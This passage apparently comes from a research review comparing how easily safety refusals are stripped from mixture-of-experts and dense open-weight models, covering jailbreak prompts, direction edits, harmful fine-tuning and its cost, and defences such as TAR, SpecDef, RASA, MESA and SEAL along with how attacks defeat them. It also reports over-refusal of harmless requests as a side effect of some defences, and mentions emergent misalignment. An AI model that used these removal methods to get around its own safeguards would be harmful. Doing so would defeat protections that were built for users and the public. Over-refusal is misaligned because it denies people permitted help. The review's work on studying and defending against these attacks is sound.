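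Size is harder to match, because an MoE model has no single dense equivalent. Researchers would need to compare each MoE model with at least two dense models, one with the same total parameters, which keeps memory roughly constant, and one with the same active parameters, which keeps the arithmetic per token roughly constant. A government might care more about a third comparison, with a dense model of the same general ability, since an attacker wants a capable model regardless of its parameter count.

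Each attack also needs an equal budget, but equal in what? Suppose it takes 100 harmful examples to bring an MoE model's refusal rate below 10%, and 50 to do the same to a dense model. The relative cost of removal is

$$R=\frac{B_{\text{MoE}}}{B_{\text{dense}}}$$

where $B$ is the smallest budget that brings refusals below a chosen level without costing more than a chosen amount of general ability. Counted in examples, $R$ is 2, so the MoE model is twice as expensive to strip. If each example takes the MoE model a tenth of the arithmetic, $R$ is 0.2 when counted in computation, and the same model is five times cheaper. A fair test would report both.

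It would also try several attacks on every model. In *TamperBench*, one attack raised harmfulness the most for 14 of the 21 models, but other attacks raised it more for the remaining seven. For MoE models, the attacks should include some that target experts and some that do not.

Young's results show some ways such a test could go wrong. The cap on first-token changes did not prevent losses of ability, so the limit should be based on benchmark scores. Counting refusals by keyword gave figures that differed from the judge's by an average of 7 points per model. Only one pair, under one type of edit, showed a difference clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, so researchers would need to repeat each attack and test several pairs.

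### Rewritten prompts

*SAFEX* makes the most direct claim that MoE models are more fragile. Lai and colleagues tested the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-32B on harmful requests, then on versions rewritten to get past refusals. The MoE model's refusal rate fell by 48.4 points, from 93.6% to 45.2%. The dense model's fell by 27.8 points, from 92.6% to 64.8%. Lai and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the MoE design is inherently fragile.

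The experiment changed only the prompts, and a model that is easy to jailbreak with prompts isn't necessarily easy to jailbreak by editing its weights. The two models were also trained differently. Alibaba gave Qwen3-32B its full post-training but trained Qwen3-30B-A3B largely to imitate bigger models. The gap between architectures is also no wider than the gap among MoE models. The four MoE models in *SAFEX* lost between 34% and 52% of their refusals, and the dense Qwen3-32B lost 30%, only slightly less than Mixtral.

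Another experiment on the same two Qwen3 models gave the opposite ranking. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Backfires* that turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 7.6% to 23.1% in the dense model, but only from 7.4% to 14.1% in the MoE model. But the switch may not have worked equally well in both. Turning reasoning off cut the dense model's score on competition maths from 42.9% to 11.7% and left the MoE model's almost unchanged at 41.7%, perhaps because the MoE model still worked through problems in its answers.

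Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, with the dense Qwen3-4B, which has a similar number of active parameters. Standard jailbreak prompts succeeded 6.9% of the time against the MoE model, compared with 17.7% against the dense one. A more adaptive attack succeeded on 10 of 50 requests, compared with 22 of 50 for the dense model. This evidence is weak because Fang ran the MoE model at lower numerical precision than the dense one and detected refusals by keyword. The preprint is also self-published and credits *SAFEX* to the wrong people.

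Fang's result and the one in *SAFEX* are compatible. The MoE model did worse than a dense model with ten times its active parameters and better than a dense model with about an eighth of its total parameters. If bigger models tend to resist rewritten prompts better, an MoE model might fall between the two without any special weakness in its design.

### The same fine-tuning for both kinds

Yan and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a matched test of weight changes. They fine-tuned four dense models and four MoE counterparts on the same maths problems, then had GPT-4.1 score their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as harmful. The MoE models had up to about twice as many active parameters as their dense counterparts and several times as many in total. One training set had ordinary worked solutions, and another had solutions that took shortcuts, such as confirming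 a first guess without checking it. The table shows the change in the share of harmful answers, in percentage points.

| Dense model and MoE counterpart | Ordinary solutions, dense | Ordinary solutions, MoE | Shortcuts, dense | Shortcuts, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.7 | −0.1 | +22.2 | +21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Phi-3.5-MoE | +5.8 | +0.7 | +21.3 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | +11.3 | +14.2 | +7.7 | +36.0 |
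| OLMo2-1B, OLMoE | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +4.6 |

After training on ordinary solutions, the share rose by an average of 6.5 points in the dense models and 3.6 in the MoE models, and Yan and colleagues concluded that MoE models are less vulnerable. After training on shortcuts, it rose more in the MoE models, by an average of about 17 points compared with 13 in the dense models. Mixtral accounts for this reversal, because without the Mistral pair the averages are 14.6 points for the dense models and 10.5 for the MoE models. Since one pair can change the result, four pairs are too few to settle which architecture is more vulnerable.

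Fine-tuning a model on narrow, harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* measures this effect in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral after fine-tuning on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The effect was weaker in sparser models, which run a smaller share of their experts for each token. But three different developers trained these models, so sparsity may not be the cause.

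Sparsity could plausibly protect refusals from accidental damage, because narrow training mostly changes the experts that process the training text and may leave experts that process other subjects much as they were. It would offer little protection against someone who trains on harmful requests, because that training changes the experts that process such requests. So even if MoE models keep their refusals better under ordinary fine-tuning, those refusals may be no harder to remove on purpose.

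### The same removal methods on both kinds

Direction edits, devised for dense models, worked about as well on the MoE models that Marbut and colleagues tested as on dense ones, so routing evidently didn't hinder them. But similar success rates don't show that removal takes less effort in an MoE model, and the design can create extra work for an attacker. According to *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, the usual dense-model edit removed only about 7% of refusals from the 320-billion-parameter MoE model. A version adapted to the architecture removed more than ten times as many, with no detected loss of ability.

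The comparison is rougher for harmful fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues trained MoE models on five times as many harmful examples as Lee and colleagues used on dense models, and still generally got a smaller share of unsafe answers. But the two groups used different examples and different versions of the judge, and fewer examples might have worked just as well on the MoE models.

### What sparsity saves

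The clearest difference is in the compute needed to process each token, and it doesn't depend on where refusals are located in the model. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 61 gigabytes and Qwen3-32B about 64, so they need nearly the same hardware. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, which comes to 6.6 billion operations for the MoE model and 64 billion for the dense one, about ten times as many.

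Training a model takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running it. Suppose someone fine-tunes both models on 250,000 tokens, using a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 61 GB | 64 GB |
| Operations per token in training | 20 billion | 192 billion |
| Total operations | 5 quadrillion | 48 quadrillion |
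| Time | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |

If the processor rents for $3 an hour, an attacker would save about 36 cents per run by using the MoE model instead of the dense one. The real saving would probably be smaller, because MoE models tend to use processors less efficiently. The saving would matter more to someone who had to repeat the run many times. A hundred runs would take about 1.4 hours and cost $4 for the MoE model, compared with 13 hours and $40 for the dense one.

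Qwen3-4B, a small dense model, needs about a fifth more arithmetic per token than the MoE model, but its weights take up only 8 gigabytes, which many home computers can hold. The MoE model's 61 gigabytes of weights require expensive or rented hardware. The MoE model is therefore cheaper to alter than a dense model of the same total size but more expensive than one with about the same active size.

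### The four costs side by side

An entry marked "measured" comes from an experiment on that kind of model. "Inferred" means it follows from the architecture or from related results, and "unknown" means no study discussed here gives a figure.

| Cost | Dense models | MoE models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 to 100 harmful examples (measured) | 500 harmful examples (measured); smallest number that would be enough (unknown) |
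| Computation | 2 to 110 minutes to edit a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters (measured); under $200 to fine-tune one with 70 billion (measured) | Under $500 to fine-tune Kimi K2.5 (measured, weak source); a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of equal total size, in the Qwen3 example (inferred) |
| Skill and time | Low, because public tools automate the work (inferred) | About ten hours for one tester of Kimi K2.5 (measured, weak source); more for attacks that have to locate experts (inferred); time a novice would need (unknown) |
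| Lost ability | From almost nothing to 18.8 points on school maths (measured) | From 0.5 to 12.4 points on general knowledge after fine-tuning (measured); loss when equally few refusals remain (unknown) |

The editing times come from Young's 2025 comparison, which used Nvidia A100 processors. Most of the other measurements come from experiments described earlier, and few can be compared across a row. For example, the figures for lost ability come from different tests after different attacks. The table therefore can't give a value of $R$ for data, skill or lost ability. For computation, it supports a value of about 0.1 per token relative to a dense model of equal total size, if both models need the same amount of training.

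### Small targets and shared work

Someone who believes that safeguards are easier to strip from MoE models can point to the small size of the targets, which may be a few per cent of neurons or less than 1% of parameters. The experts' boundaries are marked in the model file, which narrows the search. MoE models also do little arithmetic per token, so each attempt takes less compute and an attacker can try many variations and keep the best.

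Some features of mixture-of-experts models may also make removal harder than in dense models. An attacker normally has to load all the experts into memory even to use a few. Removing one source of the refusal signal may leave enough in other parts for the model to keep refusing, and larger changes to routing often damage its answers. Each expert also processes only part of the fine-tuning data. A hundred examples of 500 tokens each contain 50,000 tokens, but an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs for one token in sixteen, would process only about 3,100 of them. Attention and the routers would process all of them, however, and changing those parts alone may be enough to remove refusals.

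The existence of small targets is the weaker argument that modularity makes safeguards easier to remove, because dense models have small targets too. Showing that modularity helps an attacker would require an attack on selected experts that beats the best general-purpose attack on the same MoE model, with the same budget and the same loss of ability. Zhang and colleagues came closest to showing this when they retrained selected experts in a fraction of the time needed to retrain them all. But they did not compare that result with a small adapter or a direction edit, the low-compute methods that attackers already use on dense models.

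The tenfold reduction in compute comes from running fewer parameters per token. It would be the same if refusals were spread evenly over every expert, and it applies equally to harmless fine-tuning. On present evidence, stripping safeguards from an MoE model can take less compute than stripping them from a dense model of the same total size because the MoE model takes less compute to train and run. Nobody has shown that dividing the model into experts reduces the compute any further.

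## Making refusals resist tampering

Removing refusals takes little effort in both dense and MoE models, so some researchers have tried to make it harder before releasing the weights. Unlike SafeMoE, which works only while a company controls the training, their defences must be built into the weights and withstand tampering after release.

### Training against simulated attacks

One approach is to attack the model repeatedly during its own safety training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the best-known version, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). In each round, the developer simulates a few steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how strongly the damaged model still prefers refusals to harmful answers. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that this preference would be stronger after the same attack.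 A second training goal keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was. If this succeeds, harmful fine-tuning can't easily bring back harmful behaviour.

The method prepares a model only for attacks like the simulated ones, and simulating long attacks thousands of times would take a great deal of compute. Training this way can also make the model much less capable. *TamperBench* tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers had published. This TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. It lost some of those points because it often left out the letter of its chosen answer, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24%.

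### Derailing harmful answers

Circuit breakers, also called representation routing, target the activations that a model produces while it writes a harmful answer. The developer trains the model so that these activations move far from their original pattern, while those for harmless answers stay the same. A model that starts to comply should produce nonsense. In principle this works however the user words the request, because it depends on what the model is writing and not on recognizing a jailbreak.

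Because the model learned this disruption through training, more training can undo it. *TamperBench* tested a later variant called CRL, which separates harmful and harmless activations more explicitly. CRL lowered average harmfulness after well-meant fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but after malicious tampering the average was 0.85 with or without it.

### Slowing later training down

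A third approach tries to make all later training fail or take impractically long. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SpecDef, and works out its limits.

Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the model's error. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c\,u^2+v^2\right)$$

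With a step size of $\eta$, each step multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta c$ and $v$ by $1-\eta$. If $c$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.5, both weights halve at every step and training finishes quickly. If the developer raises $c$ to 10,000, the same step size multiplies $u$ by −4,999, which ruins the model. A step size of 0.0001 is safe for $u$, but $v$ then takes about 6,900 steps to halve. In a real model, rounding can also erase steps that small.

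SpecDef creates this steepness by greatly stretching a few weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the stretch, so the model's answers stay the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on four standard tests changed by no more than a point. Rosati and colleagues also tried it on gpt-oss-20b, making it one of the few general defences tested on an MoE model. Fine-tuning the unprotected model with an adapter reached its target in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the step size. With a strong stretch, every run wrecked the model within about ten steps. At the smallest step size, a stretch one tenth as strong sped up the attack, which reached its target in about 16 steps instead of 580.

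The method slows harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning, which takes away one of the main reasons for wanting open weights. It also doesn't protect against prompts or direction edits, because the model computes the same answers as before.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can reverse it. If the developer stretches the weights by a factor of $M$, the attacker can reduce the stretch to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model about $k$ times larger. A stretch of 10,000 falls to 10 when $k$ is 4. The developer has to square the stretch, to 100 million, to force the attacker to double $k$. Quadrupling the size of a trillion-parameter model would be very expensive, but Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is easier to undo than this because it doesn't hide what it changed. They recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse and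 conclude that stopping determined attackers will require something other than slowing down training.

### Claimed and tested durability

Researchers often report that the defences they propose withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench*, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people test them.

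Part of the gap comes from how hard the testers try. Rosati and colleagues tested nine earlier defences, including TAR and circuit breakers, that had removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They retrained the defended models on such material at five speeds. At the slowest speed, 510 steps raised the TAR model's score on a multiple-choice biology test only from 29% to 31%. At a faster speed, all nine models passed 60% within an average of 90 steps or fewer, with TAR taking 76 and circuit breakers 30. The unprotected model took 20. This experiment measured recovered knowledge, but they found that TAR also failed against harmful fine-tuning.

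*TamperBench* applies the same idea more broadly, subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering: eight forms of fine-tuning, two of them with harmless data, and one attack that alters activations while the model runs. It tried 40 settings of each attack on each model. A judge model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. *TamperBench* kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 45% had to retain at least 40.5%.

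Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had published as hardened models, including TAR and circuit breakers. TAR did best, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76, but it had lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. In a separate experiment, the researchers rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, and none reliably withstood the attacks. Two of the seven cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Even so, the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness on average.

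The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the same defence left every model at 0.82 or higher. A developer who tests only the weaker attack could therefore mistakenly conclude that the defence works well.

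*TamperBench* tested no MoE models, so it provides no direct evidence about whether these defences work better or worse on models with experts. Its 21 models are dense Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the two larger models in a follow-up test, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, are also dense.

### Getting past the defence without fine-tuning

A defence against fine-tuning may not stop other attacks. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM in a May 2026 study. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire by arranging the weights so that any training towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general competence, which should leave an attacker with a useless model.

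Kuo and colleagues attacked the protected models with a direction edit and with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. They didn't fine-tune the protected models. Prefilling had only a modest effect on the largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The direction edit changed that model's attack success rate (ASR) as follows.

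| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM barely hindered the editing attack. TAR held up better, but its HarmBench result is hard to interpret. The TAR model already gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, and Kuo and colleagues report the rate after the edit as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

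These rates also somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because they count a success if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. Someone who wants a permanently altered model must choose one version. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single version in advance, SEAM's ASR was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Allowing five versions raised the HarmBench figure to 90%.

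The direction edit works because TAR and SEAM guard against fine-tuning but leave much of the model's harmful knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues propose adding direction edits to the simulated attacks, which reduced the success of both the edit and prefilling by 10% to 20%. This helps a little, but a developer who adds defences one attack at a time will always be behind attackers.

### Repairing selected experts

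Three research groups have designed defences specifically for MoE models. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the first, RASA, in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They suspected that ordinary safety training could teach an MoE model to refuse jailbreaks by sending them to experts that were already safe, without correcting the experts that had produced the harmful answers.

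They tested this on OLMoE by giving it ordinary safety training and then forcing it to process jailbreaks with the routing it had before that training. The share of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%, depending on the jailbreak, so part of the new safety came from rerouting.

RASA trains experts and routers in separate steps. It looks for experts that run more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same request in plain words. It freezes the routers and trains only those experts to refuse, then freezes the experts and trains the routers to route jailbreaks like the plain requests. With three kinds of jailbreak in the training data, the share of harmless responses to jailbreaks of those kinds rose from 10–47% to 98–100% in OLMoE and from 4–9% to 100% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. General ability held steady. The main side effect was that Qwen3 refused 24% of harmless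 requests that sounded dangerous, up from 5%.

The repair also held when Liang and colleagues forced the repaired OLMoE to use its original routing, and at least 94% of responses stayed harmless. They also designed an attack that searches for a prompt that avoids the repaired experts and gets a harmful answer. It succeeded 12% of the time against the repaired model, compared with 60% against ordinary safety training and 85% against the original model. In long conversations, an attacker who adapted from turn to turn still succeeded about half the time against a version of RASA built for conversations.

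Liang and colleagues describe their threat model as "prompt-only", and their main experiments don't include harmful fine-tuning, which someone who holds the weights could do. In one check, they restored the repaired experts in OLMoE, 10% to 15% of those in each layer, to their original values, and harmless responses fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts left 92% of responses harmless. RASA therefore concentrates much of the safety it adds in an identifiable set of experts. An outsider could copy the old experts back only if the developer had already released an unrepaired version, but could change the same experts through fine-tuning without one.

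### Spreading safety across experts

*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It accepts the claim in *SAFEX* that safety depends on too few experts, and tries to spread safety across more of them.

They first ranked experts by how often the model uses them on a mixture of safety-related and general requests. Training the busiest experts gained little, because those already handled most safety-related requests. Training the least used ones damaged the model's other abilities. Sun and colleagues therefore favour experts in between. They score an expert's suitability as

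$$(f+a)(100-f)^2$$

where $f$ is its percentile rank, with 0 for the most used, and $a$ is a constant, set to 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The most used expert scores 100,000, one near the 27th percentile scores about 197,000, and one at the 90th scores 10,000. The final choice also takes into account how often the unaltered model uses each expert, so that the new pattern doesn't stray too far from the old one. MESA then trains the chosen experts on safety examples and teaches the routers to send harmful requests their way, while keeping the routing of ordinary requests as it was.

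MESA raised the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, from 43% to 91% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 75% to 98% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also did much less harm to the models' other abilities than ordinary safety training on the same data. Ordinary training cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on grade-school maths from 56% to 16%, while MESA raised it to 66%. Qwen3 did lose about six points on a programming test and nearly five on graduate-level science with MESA.

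Besides prompts, Sun and colleagues tested disabling the five or ten experts that harmful requests used most. MESA usually kept more of its safety than either the original model or one hardened with a method from *SAFEX*. They also ran Jiang and colleagues' search for harmful routes, which looks for a new routing change for each question. They report that on DeepSeek-V2-Lite it succeeded 15% of the time against the *SAFEX* method and never against MESA. But it never succeeded against ordinary safety training either, so this result isn't evidence that the spreading helped. Their main experiments don't cover harmful fine-tuning or direction edits.

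### Training the experts that always run

An attacker who controls the router can steer tokens away from any routed expert but not from a shared one. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains small adapters, equal to between 0.06% and 0.25% of a model's parameters, on the shared experts alone. It trains them on about 41,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the safer one. A second version, SEAL++, adds a penalty for disturbing neurons that already seem to matter for safety.

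This is the only one of the three MoE defences whose main experiments include harmful fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 300 harmful examples. The table gives ASRs for the original models and for SEAL++.

| Model | Harmful requests, original | Harmful requests, SEAL++ | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, SEAL++ | After fine-tuning, original | After fine-tuning, SEAL++ |
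|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 13.1% | 66.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% | 9.9% | 70.1% | 46.7% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 1.8% | 53.6% | 33.2% | 77.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.7% | 31.9% | 22.8% | 53.2% | 33.8% |

SEAL++ worked well against plain requests and moderately against jailbreaks, and average scores on five ordinary tests fell by at most 1.4 points. But after fine-tuning, three of the four protected models answered most harmful requests. Meng and colleagues used a single fine-tuning recipe, whereas *TamperBench* tried 40 settings per attack. That recipe was probably fairly weak, since even the unprotected Qwen3.5 reached only 53%. A more persistent attacker would presumably get further with all four models.

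Meng and colleagues also disabled neurons that seemed important for safety, much as Wu and colleagues had done. When they disabled neurons only in DeepSeekMoE's routed experts, SEAL++ lowered the attack success rate on harmful requests from 74% to 14%, even though it had not trained any of those experts. In Qwen3.5, the same attack worked better on the model protected with SEAL++, succeeding 15% of the time instead of 6%. Qwen3.5's shared expert has only 512 neurons per layer, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE, and Meng and colleagues suspect that most of Qwen3.5's safety depends on routed experts.

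Meng and colleagues tested whether a developer could get the same benefit by training routed experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, they first trained about as many parameters as they had in the shared experts, then four to five times as many.

| Experts trained | ASR, harmful requests | ASR, with neurons disabled in both kinds of expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 26.3% |
| Routed, equal budget | 22.2% | 25.9% |
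| Routed, four to five times the budget | 18.8% | 27.0% |
| Shared (SEAL++) | 13.1% | 16.6% |
| Shared and routed | 8.2% | 4.8% |

The larger budget didn't make up for the difference, and once neurons were missing, training routed experts alone gave no protection. Training both kinds worked best. However, this comparison covers only one, favourable model. Wu and colleagues had found that refusals in Qwen1.5-MoE depend more on shared experts than on routed ones. They found the reverse in DeepSeek-MoE and Hunyuan. Models without shared experts, such as gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral, can't use SEAL.

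### Does spreading refusals raise the cost of removal?

Spreading a model's refusal signal over more experts makes it harder to remove by disabling experts, but not by editing activations. Suppose ten experts contribute equally to the signal. Disabling five of them removes half of it. If the developer spreads the same signal equally over 100 experts, disabling five removes only 5%, and the attacker has to find and disable 50 to remove half. But subtracting the refusal direction from the model's activations removes the whole signal in both cases, because the subtraction acts on the sum of all the experts' contributions.

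An attacker can fine-tune a model without finding the right experts, and fine-tuning works just as well on dense models, which have no experts. In the 320-billion-parameter MoE model studied in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, refusals already depended on many parts of the model, and a single direction edit across those parts removed most of the refusals. Attention probably carries part of the refusal signal too, and RASA, MESA and SEAL don't train it.

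Spreading refusals therefore seems to defeat only methods that switch off or avoid a few experts. Those methods were already the least effective, since disabling a dozen experts left most refusals in place even in unprotected models. The results for SEAL++ suggest that stronger safety training can preserve some refusals through a fixed amount of harmful fine-tuning, but they don't show how much more fine-tuning would remove the rest. A short fine-tuning run costs about four cents in processor time on the earlier estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so forcing an attacker to train ten times as long would add less than 40 cents.

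The three defences are more useful to a company that hosts an open-weight model for others. The company's users can send prompts but can't alter the weights or the routing, and RASA and MESA work best against attacks made through prompts.

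## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the released weights

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, however strong its refusals are. A developer could instead release a model that never learned the dangerous material, or delete the part that holds it before release. Removing the refusals from such a model would make it respond to dangerous requests but would not give it the missing knowledge. Modularity could then help the developer, if dangerous knowledge can be confined to a removable part.

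### Filtering what the model reads

The simplest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to filter it from the training data, which requires no modules. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained dense models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. They used a keyword search to flag documents containing several suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

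The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge without being very dangerous themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

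The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by circuit breakers. By comparison, a hundred harmful examples are enough to remove most refusals from many dense models. If each example is 500 tokens long, this attack used about 6,000 times as much text. Circuit breakers also failed quickly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

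Removing a refusal isn't enough to restore missing knowledge, because somebody has to supply the facts. Switching off experts, changing the routing and subtracting a refusal direction don't add any facts, so they shouldn't work. O'Brien and colleagues did find that altering activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the model had to judge each answer separately. They suspect it only made the models better at guessing from the options.

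The attack was still cheap. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about $100 at $3 per processor-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. Good text may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to collect. The difficulty of getting data varies by subject, however. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model on excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

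More precise filtering can make relearning slower. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect other subjects.

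Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget something. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over circuit breakers, although the two studies measured recovery differently. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by alternating ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

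A developer may still want the model to refuse questions on the missing subject, since a model without that knowledge can give confident but wrong answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

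### Steering a topic into chosen weights

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data produces one model, without the dangerous knowledge. A developer who also wants a version with that knowledge for vetted scientists has to train a second model, and the first still learns from any dangerous document the filter misses. Gradient routing addresses both problems by letting the model learn the topic, but only in weights that the developer can delete.

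A weight's gradient is how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error, and training uses it to decide how to move the weight. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,m\,g$$

where $w$ is the weight, $g$ its gradient, $\eta$ the step size and $m$ the mask. If $m$ is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual. If $m$ is 0, the text leaves it unchanged.

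Suppose a model has a general weight $u$ and a reserved weight $v$, both starting at 0, and its output is $u+v$. For virology text, the correct output is 1. Ordinary training moves both weights equally until each reaches 0.5, so deleting $v$ leaves half of what the model learned. If the mask stops virology text from changing $u$, then $v$ grows to 1, and deleting $v$ removes everything the model learned from that text.

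The example also shows how routing might handle missing labels. If an unlabelled virology document appears after $v$ has reached 1, the model already gives the right output, so the error is zero and $u$ does not change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect absorption. In a real network, it is only partial.

Cloud and colleagues first add spare neurons to some layers. They then train on all the text, but limit how much tokens from the chosen topic can change the original neurons in those layers, a step called routing. Then they delete the spare neurons and train briefly on other text to repair the damage. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. Filtering those stories out of the training data was the most durable method when all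 of them were labelled, but routing did better when some labels were missing. Routing also made the model worse on the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it did.

They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the model's prediction error more on ordinary educational text than on dual-use biology. After the repair and retraining on two dual-use documents, the model's perplexity was about 20% higher than before on dual-use biology and 3% higher on ordinary text. The removal therefore ended up mainly affecting the intended subject, but the effect was modest, and retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

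*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a few neurons and an attention head in every layer. Text labelled as belonging to the topic changes only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains all the weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

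Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| How biology was removed | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
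| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The training data had about 137 million tokens of biology, so after masking, an attacker needed about two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model was trained on. Masking also kept more of the related sciences than the stricter filter did. In exchange, the model needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

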